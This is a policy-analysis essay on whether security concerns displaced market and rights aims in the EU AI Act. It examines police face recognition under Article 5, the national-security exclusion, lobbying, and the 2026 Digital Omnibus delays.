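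Mügge recognises that full independence is out of reach for now. The abstract of his keynote lecture, CEMES's *EU AI-policy*, says that European firms still need American hardware and funding. It also raises the question of whether the debate over sovereignty and alliance overlooks a more basic one about which AI future Europeans want. He returned to the subject in a NAVIGATOR podcast episode on whether the EU can shape AI without controlling many of the technologies behind it.

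Brookings (2026) proposes "managed interdependence", a more practical way to limit the argument from vulnerability. A government would list its dependencies layer by layer, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and act first where it can make a difference. It would buy from several suppliers and partners, and use technical standards that make it easier to switch between them. Europe could then prepare for the loss of Windows updates without having to replace every American program.

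## Whether security displaced other aims in the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The Commission began with the aims of a single market and the protection of fundamental rights. Security may have displaced those aims, as Mügge had thought possible, or competitiveness may have done so, out of concern that European companies are falling behind American and Chinese ones. The Act may also still serve its original aims. Comparing the Commission's draft with the final text is the best place to start, because it shows where the exceptions for security grew and where they shrank.

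### Face recognition by the police

Remote biometric identification is the main domestic example in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*. The ban in the 2021 proposal was narrower than Mügge's description suggests. It covered only law enforcement's use of live identification, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Shops and stadiums could have kept using such cameras, subject to data protection law, and the police could have searched recorded footage.

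The draft also let the police use live identification for three purposes: to look for specific victims of crime, such as missing children; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in 32 types of crime, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. They needed approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they could ask for it afterwards, with no deadline.

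In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live identification in public places altogether. The member states' governments wanted to keep the exceptions and got most of what they wanted in the final negotiations that December. Article 5 of the Act keeps all three purposes.

On most points, however, Article 5 is stricter than the Commission's draft. The negotiators cut the list of crimes to 16 and raised the sentence threshold to four years. Police who start without approval must request it within 24 hours, and if the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use the system. A few changes favoured the police. They may now search for any missing person, and a foreseeable terrorist attack is enough where the draft required an imminent one. The negotiators also required police to get approval before searching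 recorded footage for a known suspect, though not when they first try to identify someone.

The governments' success therefore looks large compared with the Parliament's position but small compared with the Commission's 2021 draft. Security did take precedence over privacy in the cases that Article 5 lists. But the police ended up with less freedom than the Commission had proposed, and they face a ban on live identification that does not apply to private companies. The negotiators also added prohibitions to the draft, including one on building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. If security had displaced other aims, we would expect the final Act to contain fewer restrictions than the draft.

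The transparency rules better fit the view that security displaced other aims. Police, border and asylum authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database, so journalists and campaigners will find it harder to learn which systems these authorities use. Chander and Gürses cite digital projects for the military, the police and migration control to support their broader claim about securitization.

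### The exclusion for national security

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act if they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Commission's draft had excluded only military systems, but negotiators widened the exception. The final wording also applies to any type of organisation, so it covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services.

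One can see the exclusion as a way of keeping security out of the Act. An inspector who checks software for sorting job applicants has to ask whether it is accurate and whether it discriminates, but not whether its maker comes from a rival country or whether a foreign army could use it. By Mügge's definition, these rules for civilian products are hardly securitized.

One can also see the Act's national security exemption as a way of freeing security agencies from its rules. An intelligence service that uses face recognition purely for national security does not have to meet the Act's standards for testing and human oversight or comply with the prohibitions in Article 5. Campaigners fear that governments will also label other activities, such as border control, as national security.

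These two views are compatible because they concern different systems. The exclusion keeps security reasoning out of the rules for civilian products, but it also exempts security agencies from those rules. How much this matters depends on how broadly governments interpret "national security".

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union also offers a simpler explanation, which requires no theory of securitization. It makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could not have regulated the intelligence services' own work even if its institutions had wanted to.

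However, the treaty does not explain why the exclusion covers private companies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves, and that EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) ignores this distinction and may conflict with the ruling. In 2021, governments had already tried to insert similar wording into a proposed law on electronic privacy.

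This history suggests that AI was only the latest occasion for an old dispute between the governments and the court over who controls national security. The result still gives security priority over other aims, which partly supports Mügge's account. But it is weak evidence that officials had come to see AI itself as a threat.

### Systems with more than one use

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the police also use a system that an intelligence service bought, the Act applies to it. According to Verfassungsblog, a company that wants to sell to both would have to develop one version that complies with the Act and another that does not. Vogiatzoglou doubts that the second version would be profitable, since security agencies often depend on commercial developers. If she is right, many systems will meet the Act's standards even when a security agency uses them.

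But the boundary between national and public security is hard to draw. Policing belongs to "public security", which the Act does cover. The Court of Justice distinguishes the two by the kind of threat. A threat to national security is serious and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. A terrorist plot can fall under both, and a developer who puts a system on the market cannot know which threats its buyers will face. Intelligence services and police forces also increasingly work together. Vogiatzoglou sees a bad precedent in the Pegasus affair, in which governments invoked national security to shield their use of spyware from EU oversight.

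Other laws close part of the gap. EU data protection law can still apply when an intelligence service uses personal data that an internet provider first collected. Every member state also remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

The Commission tried to keep security out of the AI Act by excluding military AI. Mügge thought this had failed because dual-use systems brought security back in. The final Act only partly supports him. It covers dual-use systems but holds them to the same standards as other systems of their kind, with some allowances for the police, so market and rights rules extend to security as well. The Carnegie Endowment wants the EU to go further and regulate dual-use AI, partly out of concern for democratic oversight. Such rules would make AI policy more securitized under Mügge's loose definition, even though their purpose would be to restrain security agencies.

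### Domestic and foreign motives

The text of a law cannot show why lawmakers wrote it. Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti (2026), in *The European Union’s Approach to Strategic Technology Governance*, looked for the motives behind the Act in strategies, legislative proposals, speeches and earlier research. They checked their findings against a few interviews and list four interviewees: two officials in the European Parliament's research service, one in the Commission's digital department and one in the EU's diplomatic service.

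They concluded that domestic concerns came first. The Act's two central aims are a better internal market and AI that is "human-centric" and trustworthy, and most of its governance provisions concern only the EU. Foreign concerns then grew as the EU tried to position itself between the United States and China.

These foreign concerns had two different effects. According to Vanhoonacker and colleagues, China's use of AI for surveillance led the EU to strengthen its protection of rights. American competition and hostility to foreign rules made it more careful not to burden its own companies. Neither response put security first. A researcher who counted every mention of China as securitization would miss that some were arguments for privacy.

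Companies pressed the competitiveness argument hard. Vanhoonacker and colleagues cite research that counted 427 organisations lobbying on the Act between 2020 and 2024, in 1,111 meetings with the Commission and members of the Parliament. American technology companies were the most prominent lobbyists from outside the EU, while Chinese ones were marginal. In June 2023, 150 businesses, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that heavy rules for the models behind generative AI would damage Europe's competitiveness. France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, supported by their governments, lobbied to exempt general-purpose AI from many safeguards. The companies won concessions but could not prevent a binding law.

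The finding that domestic concerns came first is plausible, but official documents are not the best evidence for it. The EU has wide powers over the internal market but few over security, so its lawyers have to justify an AI law mainly as a market measure, whatever its supporters privately want. Four interviews can do little to correct for this. Vanhoonacker and colleagues also group geopolitical rivalry, cyberattacks and fragile supply chains as external pressures, so their result does not show how much of the growth was about security rather than trade.

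### The race for AI

In *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* (2024), Mügge examined the Commission's AI strategy since 2018 and the negotiations on the Act. He uses "AI sovereignty" to mean the ambition for Europe to control the AI it depends on. He argued that the phrase is popular because it is vague, and that it hides three choices.

One choice is whose control should grow. European governments and companies could join forces against the United States and China, or citizens could gain power over large technology companies, including European ones. Another is whether Europe should use its independence to win the global AI race or to leave it and deal with problems such as inequality and bad jobs. The last is who should benefit. A Europe that took its duties to the rest of the world seriously would, for example, stop sending the most degrading work in the AI supply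 chain to other countries.

Mügge found that the Commission chose the same side each time. Its 2018 plan and 2021 update both repeat the phrase "AI made in Europe", and its 2020 white paper describes a race for global leadership already under way. In these documents, the Commission hardly criticises the commercial motives behind AI. It acknowledges the electricity and raw materials that AI consumes, but shows little willingness to slow down. The Parliament tried to make the Act cover environmental damage and help for people who lose out, but little of this survived.

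This finding complicates his earlier argument. In 2023 he named competitiveness among the aims that security might override, but a year later he found that it was still a strong aim. In both a race and a security contest, a rival's gain counts as a loss, but the two can lead to different rules. A government will want to restrict who can supply its power grid if it fears a Chinese attack, and to cut paperwork for its own companies if it fears losing sales.

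The 2024 study was not designed to separate these motives. None of its three questions covers whether the Commission saw the United States and China as commercial rivals or as dangers. Strategy papers written to promote investment will also contain more language about winning than a law does. The study is therefore better evidence of the Commission's ambitions than of why any particular article of the Act is worded as it is.

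### A comparison with industrial policy

Security arguments changed EU policy more clearly outside AI. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back*, co-written by the political scientist Sophie Meunier, attributes the change to pressure from abroad. China and the United States had begun to use economic dependence as a weapon and to subsidise their industries in the name of security. This allowed the Commission, without any treaty change, to win support for intervention that market-minded member states had long opposed. The Commission also won over businesses, set up new bodies to coordinate economic security, and moved from punishing unfair competition afterwards to screening for risks in advance, with emergency powers.

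The AI Act matches this pattern poorly. It created a new body, the AI Office, but to supervise AI models rather than coordinate economic security. It requires checks before sale, but the Commission took that method from product safety law. Businesses did not come to accept the Act as protection against Europe's rivals, and many kept asking for it to be scaled back.

The difference may come from what the policies do. Subsidies for chip factories give companies money, which governments can justify on security grounds, while the AI Act imposes duties on companies. A company that wants fewer duties gains little by calling AI dangerous and more by arguing that the rules will help its foreign competitors.

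### The Digital Omnibus

That argument succeeded in 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. The Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council of the member states' governments adopted it on 29 June.

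The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those built into regulated products, such as lifts or toys, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty to train their staff in AI and removed machinery from the Act's direct scope.

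Some changes made the Act stricter. The Omnibus added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The AI Office gained wider powers over systems built on general-purpose models, although national authorities still supervise those used by the police and border guards.

Officials gave economic and practical reasons for all the delays. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. They also wanted to "enhance competitiveness and innovation". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) had estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. Cyprus's deputy minister for European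 affairs, who spoke for the Council, called the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The legislators did not present the delay as a matter of national security or a response to American demands in their stated reasons.

Officials would be unlikely to admit giving in to Washington, so their silence on that point proves little. Vanhoonacker and colleagues report that the second Trump administration pressured the EU by threatening tariffs over its technology rules, linking the issue to US NATO guarantees and imposing sanctions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner. They do not connect this pressure to the Omnibus.

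The timing also counts against American pressure as the main cause. In October 2024, before Trump won his second election, EU leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's weak economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. They promised a "simplification revolution" on 8 November, three days after the vote, which was too soon to be a response to his policies. The Omnibus also did not postpone the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, many of them American, and the ban on sexual images followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. If the EU had mainly been trying to please Washington, it would have chosen different concessions. American threats may still have made the EU keener to finish simplifying its rules.

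The Omnibus fits poorly with Mügge's expectation that security would compete with commercial aims and individual rights for control of the rules. In this revision, the largest of the Act so far, the main argument was about costs to business, and the legislators left Article 2(3) and the biometric exceptions unchanged. The same simplification programme addressed security in a separate package on defence readiness. The Omnibus does not refute Mügge, who had called the outcome undecided, but it shows that rights can lose ground when security plays little part.

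The police still benefited from the delay, though nobody had to argue that public safety required it. The delay covers stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many tools for policing, border control and asylum. For instance, the duty to obtain approval before searching recorded footage for a suspect was due to take effect in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027.
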